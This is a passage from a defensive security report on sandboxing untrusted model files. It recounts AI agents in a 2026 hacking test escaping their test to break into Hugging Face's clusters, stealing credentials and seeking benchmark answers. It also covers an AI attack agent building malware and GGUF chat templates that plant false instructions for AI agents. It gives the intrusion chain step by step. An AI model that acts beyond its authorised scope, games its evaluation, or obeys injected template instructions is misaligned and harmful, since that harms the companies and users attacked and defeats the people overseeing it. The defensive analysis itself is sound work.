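MicroVMs have removed most of that difference. Firecracker's published specification allows at most 125 milliseconds from the command to start a small virtual machine until its first program starts, and at most 5 MiB of memory for Firecracker itself. The guest needs more memory for its kernel and the checkpoint. Reading a checkpoint of several gigabytes from disk takes seconds at best, so the startup time makes no practical difference to someone who opens one file at a time.

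gVisor needs no guest kernel to boot, but it adds work to many system calls. Its cost therefore depends on the program. Importing PyTorch opens a large number of small files, which gVisor slows down noticeably, while copying a large array from one part of memory to another runs at normal speed. For converting checkpoints, the delay should be tolerable.

The greater difficulty with virtual machines is often setting them up. Firecracker and Kata Containers need a host with hardware support for virtualization, and many rented cloud machines are virtual machines that don't offer it. gVisor can run on those. An engineer without suitable hardware could also rent a separate cloud machine to load the file and delete the machine afterwards, which makes the cloud provider responsible for the virtual-machine boundary. On a Mac, Docker already runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a kernel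 flaw alone would not give a payload access to the whole laptop. Any folder that the engineer shares with the container is still exposed.

### Graphics processors as a way in

Giving a sandbox a GPU weakens all these boundaries. In a container, hardened or not, the code sends commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. The driver is large and complicated, and a system-call filter offers little protection because it can't distinguish harmful GPU commands from harmless ones.

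gVisor supports the NVIDIA toolkit, but this brings in the toolkit's flaws. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 also attached the host's files to a gVisor sandbox, although taking over the host from there required changes to the attack on some versions of Linux. gVisor's substitute kernel couldn't prevent this, because the helper did the damage from outside the sandbox.

Passthrough can give a full virtual machine control of a whole graphics card. The driver then runs in the virtual machine's own kernel, so a flaw in the driver doesn't immediately expose the host. Kata Containers can do this with a larger hypervisor such as QEMU. Firecracker didn't support graphics cards for a long time, because its developers kept the simulated hardware to a minimum. Passthrough usually reserves the card for one virtual machine at a time, which raises costs when many jobs need to share it.

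Converting a checkpoint usually requires no GPU. GPUs speed up training and running a model because they multiply large arrays quickly, but a converter only reads the arrays from one file and writes them to another, which an ordinary processor can do. Checkpoints often record that their arrays were on a GPU when saved, and PyTorch then tries to put them back on one. The `map_location` setting in PyTorch's load function can place them in the computer's main memory instead. The machine needs enough main memory to hold the arrays, which can be hundreds of gigabytes for the largest models, although publishers normally split such models into many files that a converter can handle one by one.

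A defender can therefore do the conversion without the NVIDIA toolkit, and it is best not to install the toolkit on that host at all. The toolkit makes itself Docker's default way of starting containers, so its helper may run even when a container doesn't request a GPU.

A few checkpoints won't load this way because their libraries don't start without a GPU. Those need a virtual machine with its own GPU. For the rest, the engineer needs a GPU only afterwards, to run the safetensors version.

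## The July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset workers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of their hacking skills took control of several of Hugging Face's production clusters. They got in by uploading dataset files and configurations, not checkpoints, and took control using stolen credentials rather than a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor. The case still matters for checkpoints because a production worker (a program that processes jobs in the background) was parsing strangers' uploads while it held secrets, much as the conversion service did in 2024.

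Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The companies agree on the route the agents took, but some of their times and counts differ.

According to the timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, made between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts the actions by day, with the most, 7,677, on Saturday, July 11. The agents read their first secrets from a worker early that morning and had administrator access to whole clusters before midnight.

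### How a worker handles an uploaded dataset

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models. When someone uploads a dataset, a worker opens it and shows the first rows on the site, so visitors can look at the data without downloading all of it. The uploader can include a configuration that names the parts of the dataset and where to find them, and a part of the worker called the loader follows it. The workers ran in pods on a production Kubernetes cluster.

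The agents had no network connection to that cluster. They could control only the contents of a dataset they uploaded, and they needed an account to upload one. On July 10, one agent found 14 working user tokens exposed in a public dataset, all with permission to write to the platform.

The agents first tried to have a worker fetch web addresses for them, including the address of the cloud metadata service. According to Elastic, which sells security software, these attempts failed because the loader checked each address against an allow-list and rejected any outside Hugging Face's platform before fetching it. The agents then turned to files already on the worker, which the allow-list didn't cover.

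### A data file that returned the worker's secrets

HDF5 is a format for large arrays of data. A feature called external raw storage lets an HDF5 file name another file that holds the array's numbers, which saves people from copying very large arrays. A program that opens the HDF5 file then reads the other file and treats its contents as part of the array.

The agents uploaded a dataset made up of three HDF5 files, each of which said its data was stored in another file, on the worker. One of those files was where Linux lists a running program's environment variables, and the other two contained parts of the worker's source code. When the worker opened the dataset, it read these three local files and returned their contents as if they were rows of data.

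According to OpenAI's table of events, an agent uploaded the dataset at 04:35 UTC on July 11, and the worker returned its environment at 04:38. By 05:04, agents had posted Hugging Face's credentials to a shared message board. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a retelling by a company that sells identity-security software, lists AWS keys and a fixed database password among the environment's contents.

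None of the attacker's code ran during this theft. The HDF5 software worked as designed, with the worker's permissions. The file named no functions to call, so a pickle scanner would have found nothing and a restricted loader would have blocked nothing. A system-call filter would also have allowed the theft, since a loader has to open and read files. A virtual machine would not have helped either, because the secrets would have been inside it with the loader.

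Delinea argues that this file disclosure deserves more attention than the code execution that followed, which most commentators focused on. Delinea sells tools for managing credentials, so the argument suits its business, but OpenAI's timeline supports it. Production credentials leaked from the worker about eleven and a half hours before the first command that OpenAI could confirm.

Later that day, an agent used HDF5 differently, with a specially made file that caused a worker to read beyond the memory it should have used and return a limited amount of the adjacent data. Moving a password from the environment into the program's memory would therefore not have made it entirely safe. The same concerns apply to some checkpoints, because Keras, a library for building models, has long been able to save weights in HDF5.

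### A configuration field evaluated as code

The second way in did run the agents' code. A dataset configuration can describe a large file as a set of pieces, giving each piece's source file and starting position. The position should be a number, but the loader also accepted templates, which are text with placeholders that a program fills in, and passed them to the template library Jinja2.

Jinja2 can evaluate expressions inside a template. It has a restricted mode for untrusted templates, but the loader didn't use it. The agents put an expression where the loader expected a number, and evaluating it gave them access to Python's ordinary functions. They could then run any code in the worker, much as they could have with a malicious pickle.

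OpenAI dates the first confirmed command to 16:07 on July 11. But according to Delinea's account of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents used a command to read the pod's cluster token at 10:10, so they may have been running code in a worker about six hours earlier.

The source code the agents had stolen probably helped them, because it showed how the loader acted on a configuration. Once they could run commands, they installed a small control program that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new instructions every five seconds. These checks were mixed in with traffic that the workers needed anyway. By OpenAI's count, the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

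### From the worker to the machine

The agents read the control-plane token in the worker's pod. Like Wiz's researchers in 2024, they also got the credentials of the node (the machine running the pod) from the metadata service and used them to log in to the cluster as that node.

Wiz had recommended a setting to block pods' access to the metadata service. According to noze, Hugging Face applied such a block across the cluster only after the July 2026 intrusion. Any changes the company made in 2024 did not protect the dataset workers.

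OpenAI reports that when one agent tried to use the node's identity to list more of the cluster and read its secrets, the control plane denied the requests. But a node can request tokens for the pods running on it, because those pods need them. One of the pods belonged to the storage driver, a program that connects disks and other storage to pods. The agents requested tokens in the driver's name, and these were valid for 24 hours.

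This gave them much more power, because of two settings:

- Hugging Face had allowed the storage driver to create pods anywhere in the cluster.
- The cluster had no rule against creating a privileged pod, which has almost the same rights as the host's administrator.

The agents used the driver's tokens to create a privileged pod with the host's entire file system attached. According to noze, this gave them root on the node at 19:53. They got out of the worker's container without breaking its isolation, because the control plane started the new pod for them with hardly any. Patching the kernel or putting the worker in a microVM would not have prevented this step if the worker could still reach the metadata service and the control plane.

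Six minutes later, the agents logged in to the internal database behind the dataset service using the fixed password from the worker's environment. The database required no further check. They also set up self-restarting footholds on eleven nodes.

### From the machine to the other clusters

Between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's secrets, including one entry that held 136 keys. Anyone with permission to read one of these keys could read all 136. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as tracing everything that happened afterwards to this entry.

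One of them was a key for Hugging Face's VPN, a private network for its staff and internal systems. The company had issued the key to its automated build systems, and anyone who held it could add devices to the network. The agents enrolled their first device at 21:23 and enrolled devices 181 times in all, which shows that the VPN wasn't checking where the requests came from or limiting how many could use the same key.

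Another key belonged to an internal service that connected users and programs to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given this service the same credential for many clusters and put it in a built-in Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. At 22:43, the agents used the credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, going from running code in a single worker to this level of access had taken them about thirteen hours.

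Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about how far this access went. According to Delinea, Hugging Face found traces of the same access on every cluster that accepted the shared credential, and concluded that the agents reached most of them. OpenAI describes a list of about 54 clusters, administrator-level access to one of them, and a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face could check the clusters' own records, so its broader account is probably safer to rely on.

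The agents also stole a signing key that Hugging Face used to create identity tokens. A stolen token gives access only until it expires, but someone with the signing key can keep making new tokens that pass signature checks.

### The controls that held and the ones that failed

The following table draws mainly on lists that Delinea and Anzenna, another security company, compiled from Hugging Face's timeline.

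| Control | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list for web addresses in the dataset loader | held | The loader refused every outside address, and the agents switched to local files. |
| Limits on the node's role in Amazon's cloud | held | Amazon refused every request that would have changed something. |
| Limits on access to the credential store and cluster keys | held | The systems refused 84 operations. |
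| Private connection to the site's main database | held | Two attempts to connect timed out. |
| Rules on what the automated build system may run | mostly held | The agents got a test program to run but shipped no altered code. |
| Checks on configuration fields | failed | The loader evaluated a template as code. |
| Keeping secrets out of the worker's environment | failed | One data file was enough to read them. |
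| Blocking the metadata service | failed | Code in a pod obtained the node's credentials. |
| Limits on creating pods | failed | The storage driver's tokens could create a privileged pod. |
| Separate credentials for each cluster | failed | One stolen credential opened most of the clusters. |
| Urgent alerts | failed | The security software recognised the attack but didn't call anyone. |

None of the controls that held depended on a person noticing the attack in time, as Delinea points out, but the alerts did. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring system combined signals from several sources into a clear sign of an attack. However, it did not rate the alert as urgent or page the on-call team, and the intrusion ran through a weekend.

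The attack would have been hard to notice from its individual steps. Delinea counted only 271 recovered actions from the phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. Many of the others were failed attempts, and 4,914 took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents had broken into anything at Hugging Face.

Some of the successes in the table mattered less than they appear to. For example, the allow-list worked but hardly hindered the agents, because the same loader gave them two other ways in. A better rule would have let the loader open only the files in the upload, whether the configuration gave a web address or a location on the disk.

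The limits on the cloud role may not have faced a determined attack either. The agents sent their destructive requests as dry runs, which check whether the caller has permission without carrying out the action. Amazon's responses show that the role lacked the permissions, so an intruder who wanted to do damage would have failed with the same requests, but would also have had a reason to look for a different role.

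OpenAI reports that an agent changed a private code repository, opened a draft pull request and got the build system to run a program that contacted an outside address. The pull request was closed and the branch deleted before the change reached Hugging Face's products. This access to the build system was probably the most dangerous the agents had, because thousands of other companies install Hugging Face's software.

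### A worker with nothing to steal

Hugging Face could have split the dataset workers' job in the same way as the conversion service's. One program would open the dataset in a container with no credentials and no connection to the metadata service or the control plane, and write out the first rows. A second program, with the database password, would check the rows and store them.

With this arrangement, the HDF5 file would still have returned the worker's environment variables, but they would have contained no passwords. The template would still have run the agents' code, but in a container where it could not obtain the node's identity or request a privileged pod. The agents would have needed a kernel flaw or a weakness in the second program to go further.

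Replacing the worker after every dataset would have helped much less on its own. The first theft took about three minutes and needed only one dataset. Each new worker would have started without the control program but with the same secrets in its environment, and the agents could have uploaded another dataset.

### What the agents accessed

According to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier reproduces, the agents accessed five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest they held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym, two sets of hacking problems for testing AI systems. Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to find the answers to their test. The only other customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

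The agents read the internal database, but its audit log shows no changes from the compromised nodes, and the network records show no bulk copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also found that its published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents.

The five datasets include only customers' content, but the agents also took a good deal from Hugging Face itself. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained passwords for production databases, tokens for the company's messaging system and dozens of keys for other companies' services. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, found that the agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their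 test.

The accounts also differ on how the signing key was used. Delinea reports that Hugging Face had seen forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI later described an agent using a forged token to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account. The file may well belong to one of the five datasets, which would leave the total unchanged. But the difference shows how hard it is to trace forged tokens in a victim's records, because they look like genuine ones.

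Two outside groups found material that confirms the agents copied data out. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* lists 547 objects in two public repositories that the agents had used, and HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them. The retrieved objects included stolen files with their contents largely intact. The Swarm traces researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from links the agents had created with a public link-shortening service.

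### Why Hugging Face rebuilt its machines

Hugging Face closed both ways into the dataset workers, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised nodes. According to Delinea, it also wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters as a precaution, and shut down the internal service with the shared credential in order to replace it.

To clean the nodes, the team would have had to find everything the agents had changed. With root on a node, the agents could have altered any program on it, including the tools an investigator would use to look for changes. Hatagale notes that deleting the agents' pods would not have been enough, because the footholds on the eleven nodes restarted themselves. If the team had missed one, the agents could have used it to return.

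The team can rebuild a node without knowing what the agents did to it. It needs a clean copy of the node's software and a list of the machines to replace. Replacing a node in a Kubernetes cluster is usually fairly easy, since the control plane can move most of its pods to other nodes in the meantime. Rebuilding a whole cluster is a much bigger job, and Hugging Face's decision to do it suggests that it could not rule out changes to the control plane.

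The order of the work also matters. If Hugging Face had rebuilt the workers without changing the loader, another hostile dataset could have compromised them within minutes. If it had put new passwords on a node that was still compromised, the agents could have read those too.

### Replacing the credentials

Rebuilding a machine doesn't cancel credentials an intruder has already copied. For example, on July 19, agents in a separate test run found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared store of software packages on OpenAI's own systems. They used it to make themselves administrators of the store again. They didn't need a hidden program on the machine, because the store still accepted the key.

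Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had taken. According to Delinea, it then replaced all the tokens and credentials that its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered. These included VPN keys, database passwords, cloud keys and the keys for signing tokens. It also advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

Delinea attributes the wide rotation to how Hugging Face had managed its credentials. Many lasted a long time, several systems shared them, and one secret held 136 credentials. After a theft, the owner of such a credential can't easily prove where the thief didn't use it, so replacing everything is safer.

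The investigation provides a stronger reason. Hugging Face's first automated search of the captured traffic missed most of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded them. After investigators worked out the encoding, they found about four times as many. If the company had revoked only the credentials found in the first search, roughly three quarters of those it eventually identified would have kept working.

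Even the longer list did not show everywhere the secrets had gone. On September 21, the Swarm traces researchers told Hugging Face about their collection of links, some of which contained Hugging Face's access keys. Anyone could have opened the links during the previous two months. Hugging Face recognised the attack code but had not known about those links. The keys no longer worked by then because the company had revoked them all in July.

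## Malicious models of 2026 that need no pickle

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not use a pickle file, and a malicious model doesn't need one either. Safetensors weights can't hold code, but a model repository usually contains other files. Some are Python programs that run during loading, and a sandbox confines them just as it confines a pickle's payload. Others hold text that does harm only when someone uses the model, after the loading sandbox has been discarded.

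### Python files beside the weights

To run a model, a program needs the numbers in the model's layers and code that specifies how the layers fit together. For common designs, Hugging Face's own libraries contain that code. Transformers is mainly for language models, and diffusers is for models that generate images, video and audio. A small configuration file in the repository names the design. An engineer calls one function, `from_pretrained`, which downloads the files, reads the configuration and assembles the model.

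If the libraries don't yet include a model's design, the publisher can add Python files to the repository and name them in the configuration. Loading the model then runs a stranger's code, so the libraries stop with an error unless the engineer turns on `trust_remote_code`. *FaceHugger*, a report by Zaban and Shani (2026) for the security company Zafran, shows that the error message in diffusers includes a link to the code and an invitation to inspect it.

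With the setting on, the code has all the permissions of the program that loads the model. Reading the code first helps only if the version read is the version that runs. Zaban and Shani found that transformers sometimes fetched the configuration and the code in separate steps, and used a newer version of the code if one had appeared in between. The owner of a well-regarded repository could therefore add malicious code briefly and then remove it. The library printed a warning but still ran the new code. Requesting one exact version of the code prevents this.

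Some attackers ask people to run a script. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a Python file that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that it had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but that someone was suspected of inflating the count to make the model look trustworthy. The count is therefore poor evidence of how many people the attack reached.

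### Library flaws that ran code without consent

In 2026, researchers published several flaws that let a repository run code even when `trust_remote_code` is off. Many companies treat a ban on this setting as sufficient protection.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372. When the transformers library read a model's configuration, it copied every field into its own internal settings without checking which fields a stranger should control. One of these settings specifies the code for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded a Python package from that repository and ran it, a feature Hugging Face had built so that people could share faster attention code. An attacker could exploit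 this by adding one line to a model's configuration file, and the model would still work.

The flaw affected transformers from version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, through the 5.2 series, but only on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Version 5.3.0 fixed it on March 4, 2026, and *CVE-2026-4372*, in the public vulnerability database OSV, advises upgrading to that version or later. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in those six months, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. It argues that the need for kernels concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because servers with graphics processors commonly have the package. Those servers are attractive targets, but the kernels figure is still the better guide to how many machines were exposed. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of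 weekly downloads.

A second flaw in transformers, CVE-2026-5241, was in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration and used it for a nested part of the model. An attacker could therefore enable the setting there even if the engineer had disabled it. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists version 5.2.0 as affected and rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10.

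The diffusers flaws had a common cause. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model, then looked for the code again when it assembled the model. An attacker could get past the check by making the second step find code that the first had missed:

- In CVE-2026-44827, the assembly step built a file name from an empty setting and ran any file in the repository with that name. The download step didn't recognise the file as custom code.
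- In CVE-2026-45804, the library fetched the configuration with one request and the remaining files with another. An attacker who changed the repository between the two could slip code in. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the attack would have caught only an occasional user of a popular model.
- CVE-2026-44513 covers three variants. In two, the engineer names a second repository as the source of some code, and the library never checks that repository. In the third, the engineer loads a model from a folder on disk, and the custom code in the folder runs unchecked.

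Zaban and Shani reported the first two on March 19, 2026, and credit a GitHub user named Vancir with the third. Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed all of them by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives May 1.

The last variant matters to anyone who uses a sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* explains that the check was part of the download function, so any load that skipped the download also skipped the check. An engineer who copied a repository into a sandbox and loaded it from disk, which is otherwise good practice, unknowingly bypassed it. This would have mattered little in a sandbox with no credentials and no network, but on a laptop the same local copy could have been more dangerous than a direct download.

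A sandbox without network access also stops attacks that need to download something while the model loads. With CVE-2026-4372, the library's download of the attacker's package would have failed. Blocking the network would not have stopped CVE-2026-44827, because the malicious file arrives with the rest of the repository.

An engineer who needs only the weights can avoid all of these flaws by opening the safetensors file directly, since the program then never reads the configuration or the Python files. To run the model later, they can take the architecture from an up-to-date library and check the configuration for fields the architecture doesn't use.

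### The credential stealer that JFrog found

JFrog's *The Agent That Robbed Itself* reported two malicious models on November 24, 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new Hugging Face account had published the first model that day as a version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 language model. Its files contained a credential stealer instead of a model. The configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran if someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on. Two pickle files held the same payload, but PyTorch's restricted loader would have refused them.

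The stealer copied the environment variables of its own process and of the first process in the container, along with any Kubernetes token it found. It also recorded details of the machine, its network routes and its GPUs. It saved everything as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

The payload first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had built the model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the builder was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent had tested its malicious model in an environment that held its own credentials and could reach the internet. The stealer published the agent's OpenAI key, its database password and its list of tasks. The stolen data also showed that the agent was running a phishing server. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

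Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new user name. This one had no weights, only Python code and the files needed to make a library run it. Hugging Face's scanning produced no warning because there was no pickle to inspect. The payload looked for the folders and database settings of what seems to be a particular model-serving platform, so the operator may have been targeting a specific victim.

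Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, so the case provides little evidence about how often such attacks succeed. The attacker needed no flaw in a library, a container or the kernel. The stealer would have worked on anyone who loaded the model with the setting on, in a container that held credentials and could reach Hugging Face.

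### Why access to one site is not the same as no network

A sandbox that downloads its own models needs some network access. A common compromise is an egress allow-list, which lets traffic out only to named sites. If the list contains only Hugging Face, a payload can't contact a server the attacker runs elsewhere.

Allowing connections only to Hugging Face would not have stopped the stealer that JFrog found. Hugging Face accepts uploads from anyone with an account, and the payload carried a token for the attacker's account. Removing the victim's own Hugging Face token would not have prevented the upload either, although a sandbox without credentials would have held little to steal.

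Attackers can also use the same site to deliver code and instructions. The July intruders did this, and HiddenLayer's *Hugging Face Agent Intrusion Analysis* adds that they kept their tools there alongside the stolen data. In April 2026, JFrog described a malicious JavaScript package that did much the same. According to VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face*, it downloaded its payloads from an attacker's repository and uploaded stolen data to datasets. The package that exploited CVE-2026-4372 would also have come from Hugging Face, so the allow-list would have let it in.

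These attacks work because an ordinary allow-list checks where a connection goes, not which account it uses or whether it carries data in or out. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let their model-loading servers download from Hugging Face but block uploads to it. This is a real improvement for a server that needs a connection. But the requests are encrypted, so a proxy (a program that relays the traffic) has to decrypt them to tell an upload from a download. The rule also has to cover every way of writing to the site, including any that Hugging Face adds later. Even then, a payload could download new instructions.

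If a program only loads or converts a file, the defender can avoid the whole problem by downloading the files before the sandbox starts, as in the divided version of the conversion service, and giving the sandbox no network connection. The download program should copy one exact version of the repository. It should not use `from_pretrained`, because that function also loads the model, and any code in the repository would run while the network was still available.

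Fetching first also prevents the files from changing between a check and the load, which makes the 0.3-second attack on diffusers impossible. Some models will fail to load because they depend on a second repository. This is inconvenient, but the engineer learns from the error about a dependency they would otherwise have missed, and can inspect the second repository before copying it too.

### GGUF models with poisoned chat templates

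GGUF is a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* attributes its popularity partly to convenience. One file holds everything needed to run the model, usually with the weights stored at lower precision, which can make the file 50–75% smaller.

The file also holds a chat template, a small program written in the Jinja2 template language. Before every reply, it combines the user's messages, the earlier replies and any standing instructions into the single text that the model reads. Users normally see only their own messages and the model's answers, so they don't notice if the template adds something else.

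On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

An account called Mir2k published two of them, advertised as uncensored. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights. Loaders ignored it because they read only the arrays whose locations are listed in the GGUF file's header. The templates were clean at first, but on November 26, four days after creating the repositories, the attacker replaced them with templates that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a certain command. Pasting the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. According to ThreatRoundup's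 *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program gave the attacker remote control, recorded keystrokes, and stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at AI agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands and use other software. If the user's message contained a common two-word phrase, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download a script from a website and run it. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

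The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. Düzgün notes that fewer people may have been affected, and the number is probably much lower. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that activates it, and the later versions did nothing unless the user pasted a strange command. The three timdedid models, with 482 downloads between them, could do harm only through an agent with permission to run commands.

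Five models out of more than three million is also a very low rate, although a scan finds only the kinds of attack it is designed to detect. Malspark parsed 572,184 templates, and a template that quietly recommended a bad software package would have been harder to recognise than one containing a PowerShell command.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an exact copy of one timdedid file still available on Ollama's site, with 173 downloads. Taking down a repository also does not remove copies that people have already saved.

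### Why a loading sandbox would see nothing

If an engineer had opened any of these five files in a monitored sandbox, the record would have shown a program reading a large file into memory. Loading the file would not have started another program or opened a connection, and the hidden Windows program would have stayed in the file as unread data.

The template doesn't run until someone sends the model a message, and it only produces text. Programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine without access to Python or the operating system. The attacks Düzgün found didn't require escaping that engine, because they relied on the user or the agent to run the command.

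Test conversations might have revealed some of this. A tester who read the Mir2k models' answers after November 26 would have seen the command at once, but a test on November 25 would have found ordinary answers. A test of the timdedid models would have needed the right phrase and probably a tool for running commands. Attackers can choose much rarer phrases. Düzgün cites a study by Fogel and colleagues (2026) that tried poisoned templates, including some that stayed inactive until a trigger appeared, on 18 models and four programs for running them.

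Discarding the sandbox doesn't help either, because the danger is in the model file, which the engineer keeps. Converting the file to safetensors would remove the hidden program, because the converter copies only the arrays. But safetensors models also use chat templates, which are stored in a separate file. If the engineer copies that file along with the converted weights, the poisoned template is copied too.

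A template can also attack the program that runs it. In the first of the two models that JFrog found, the template tried to escape from Jinja2 and run Python code, as the July intruders' dataset configuration did. Transformers blocks the attempt by running templates in a restricted mode, but ThreatRoundup warns that some model servers don't. Such a payload would run when the server handled its first conversation, so the server needs its own isolation even if another machine has already loaded the file safely.

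### Checking the template and limiting what the output can do

A template is much easier to inspect than a model's weights because it is readable text. Long templates with rules for many tools can be tedious to read, but most community models are modified versions of a well-known company's model, so an engineer can compare the template with the company's original and read only the differences. llama.cpp also lets users supply their own template instead of using the one in the file.

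Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks templates and looks for data after the weights without running anything. It can also write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files. Any check applies only to the version the engineer examined. Someone who approved a Mir2k model on November 25 and let a program download the latest version two days later would have received the poisoned template.

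The other protection is to limit what the model's text can cause. For a person, this means understanding a suggested command before running it. But people paste commands from chatbots every day, and the Mir2k attack relied on this habit. Asking a user to approve each of an agent's commands has the same weakness.

An agent's permissions are easier to control. ThreatRoundup recommends running any local agent that can execute commands in a disposable virtual machine, rather than on a computer with the user's real accounts. If a timdedid model had persuaded an agent to run the script there, the script would have found no browser passwords or company keys. An egress allow-list would also have blocked access to the website hosting the script, though another attacker could host a script on an allowed site.

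Isolating an agent is harder than isolating a loader. A loader runs for a few minutes and needs only the file, whereas a useful agent may need to spend weeks reading email, changing source code or searching the web. Its owner can't remove every credential, but can choose credentials that permit only the agent's task, and can require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo.

These limits also cover attacks that template checks can't find. An attacker could train a model to suggest a harmful command when its input contains a certain phrase, with a clean template and no code hidden in the file. The trigger would be spread through the weights, where nobody could read it, but a person or program would still have to run the command.

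## What security policies and government guidance ask for

Software projects, government agencies and standards groups have published advice on handling untrusted models. Much of it recommends using a sandbox, but very little covers which credentials or networks the sandbox may access, and hardly any mentions destroying the sandbox afterwards.

### The software projects' policies

PyTorch's developers ask people to "prefer" an isolated environment for untrusted models, such as a container or virtual machine. llama.cpp's developers use almost the same sentence but start it with "Always". Their wording is stronger even though their file format is safer, since GGUF files don't run Python code when loaded and PyTorch's pickle files can.

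TensorFlow's developers tell anyone who needs to run an untrusted model to do so in a sandbox. In an older version of their security policy, they explained that this was because TensorFlow may read and write files, use the network and start other programs, all with the permissions of its own process. Those are also good reasons to restrict network access, but the developers didn't draw that conclusion, and the current policy no longer includes the list.

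The PyTorch policy supplied with version 2.6.0 calls the restricted loader, `weights_only`, "secure to our knowledge", and says that loading an untrusted checkpoint with it off "MUST never be done". The first statement is out of date, because GitHub Advisory Database published a flaw in the loader in January 2026. The second makes no exception for a sandbox. Taken literally, it forbids opening the checkpoints that the restricted loader refuses, which Kellas and colleagues found in about 15% of popular pickle-only repositories. An engineer who needs one of those has to guess whether a sandbox makes loading it acceptable.

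NVIDIA's *Security*, the policy for its Model Optimizer library, has a single line for users on the subject: "Run with least privilege and isolate workloads." Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. The rules for code contributors are much more specific. Anyone who wants to turn `weights_only` off must explain in the code why the file is trustworthy, then request a review.

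NVIDIA also tells contributors to keep passwords out of the code and put them in environment variables or private configuration files. This helps contributors avoid publishing a password by accident, but it doesn't protect the password from a payload in a model file, as with the bot's token in Hugging Face's conversion service.

Hugging Face's page on pickle recommends trusted authors, signed uploads and other file formats, but doesn't mention a sandbox. It describes the site's scanner as "not 100% foolproof". Parts of the page are clearly old, since it still calls safetensors an experiment. It also says that TensorFlow checkpoints are unaffected. That is fair with regard to pickle, but TensorFlow's developers warn that if a program builds a file path from a value in the checkpoint, a malicious checkpoint can change which file the program reads or writes.

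TorchServe, an unmaintained PyTorch program for serving models, runs the Python code included in model archives. PyTorch's security page for TorchServe warns that loading an untrusted archive in a container "does not guarantee isolation from a security perspective". The page doesn't explain why, but a container shares its host's kernel, which would be reason enough. The page recommends auditing the code or getting it from a trusted source, and doesn't suggest using a virtual machine instead.

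The main PyTorch policy gives containers as an example of secure isolation, but the TorchServe page says, more accurately, that they may not provide it.

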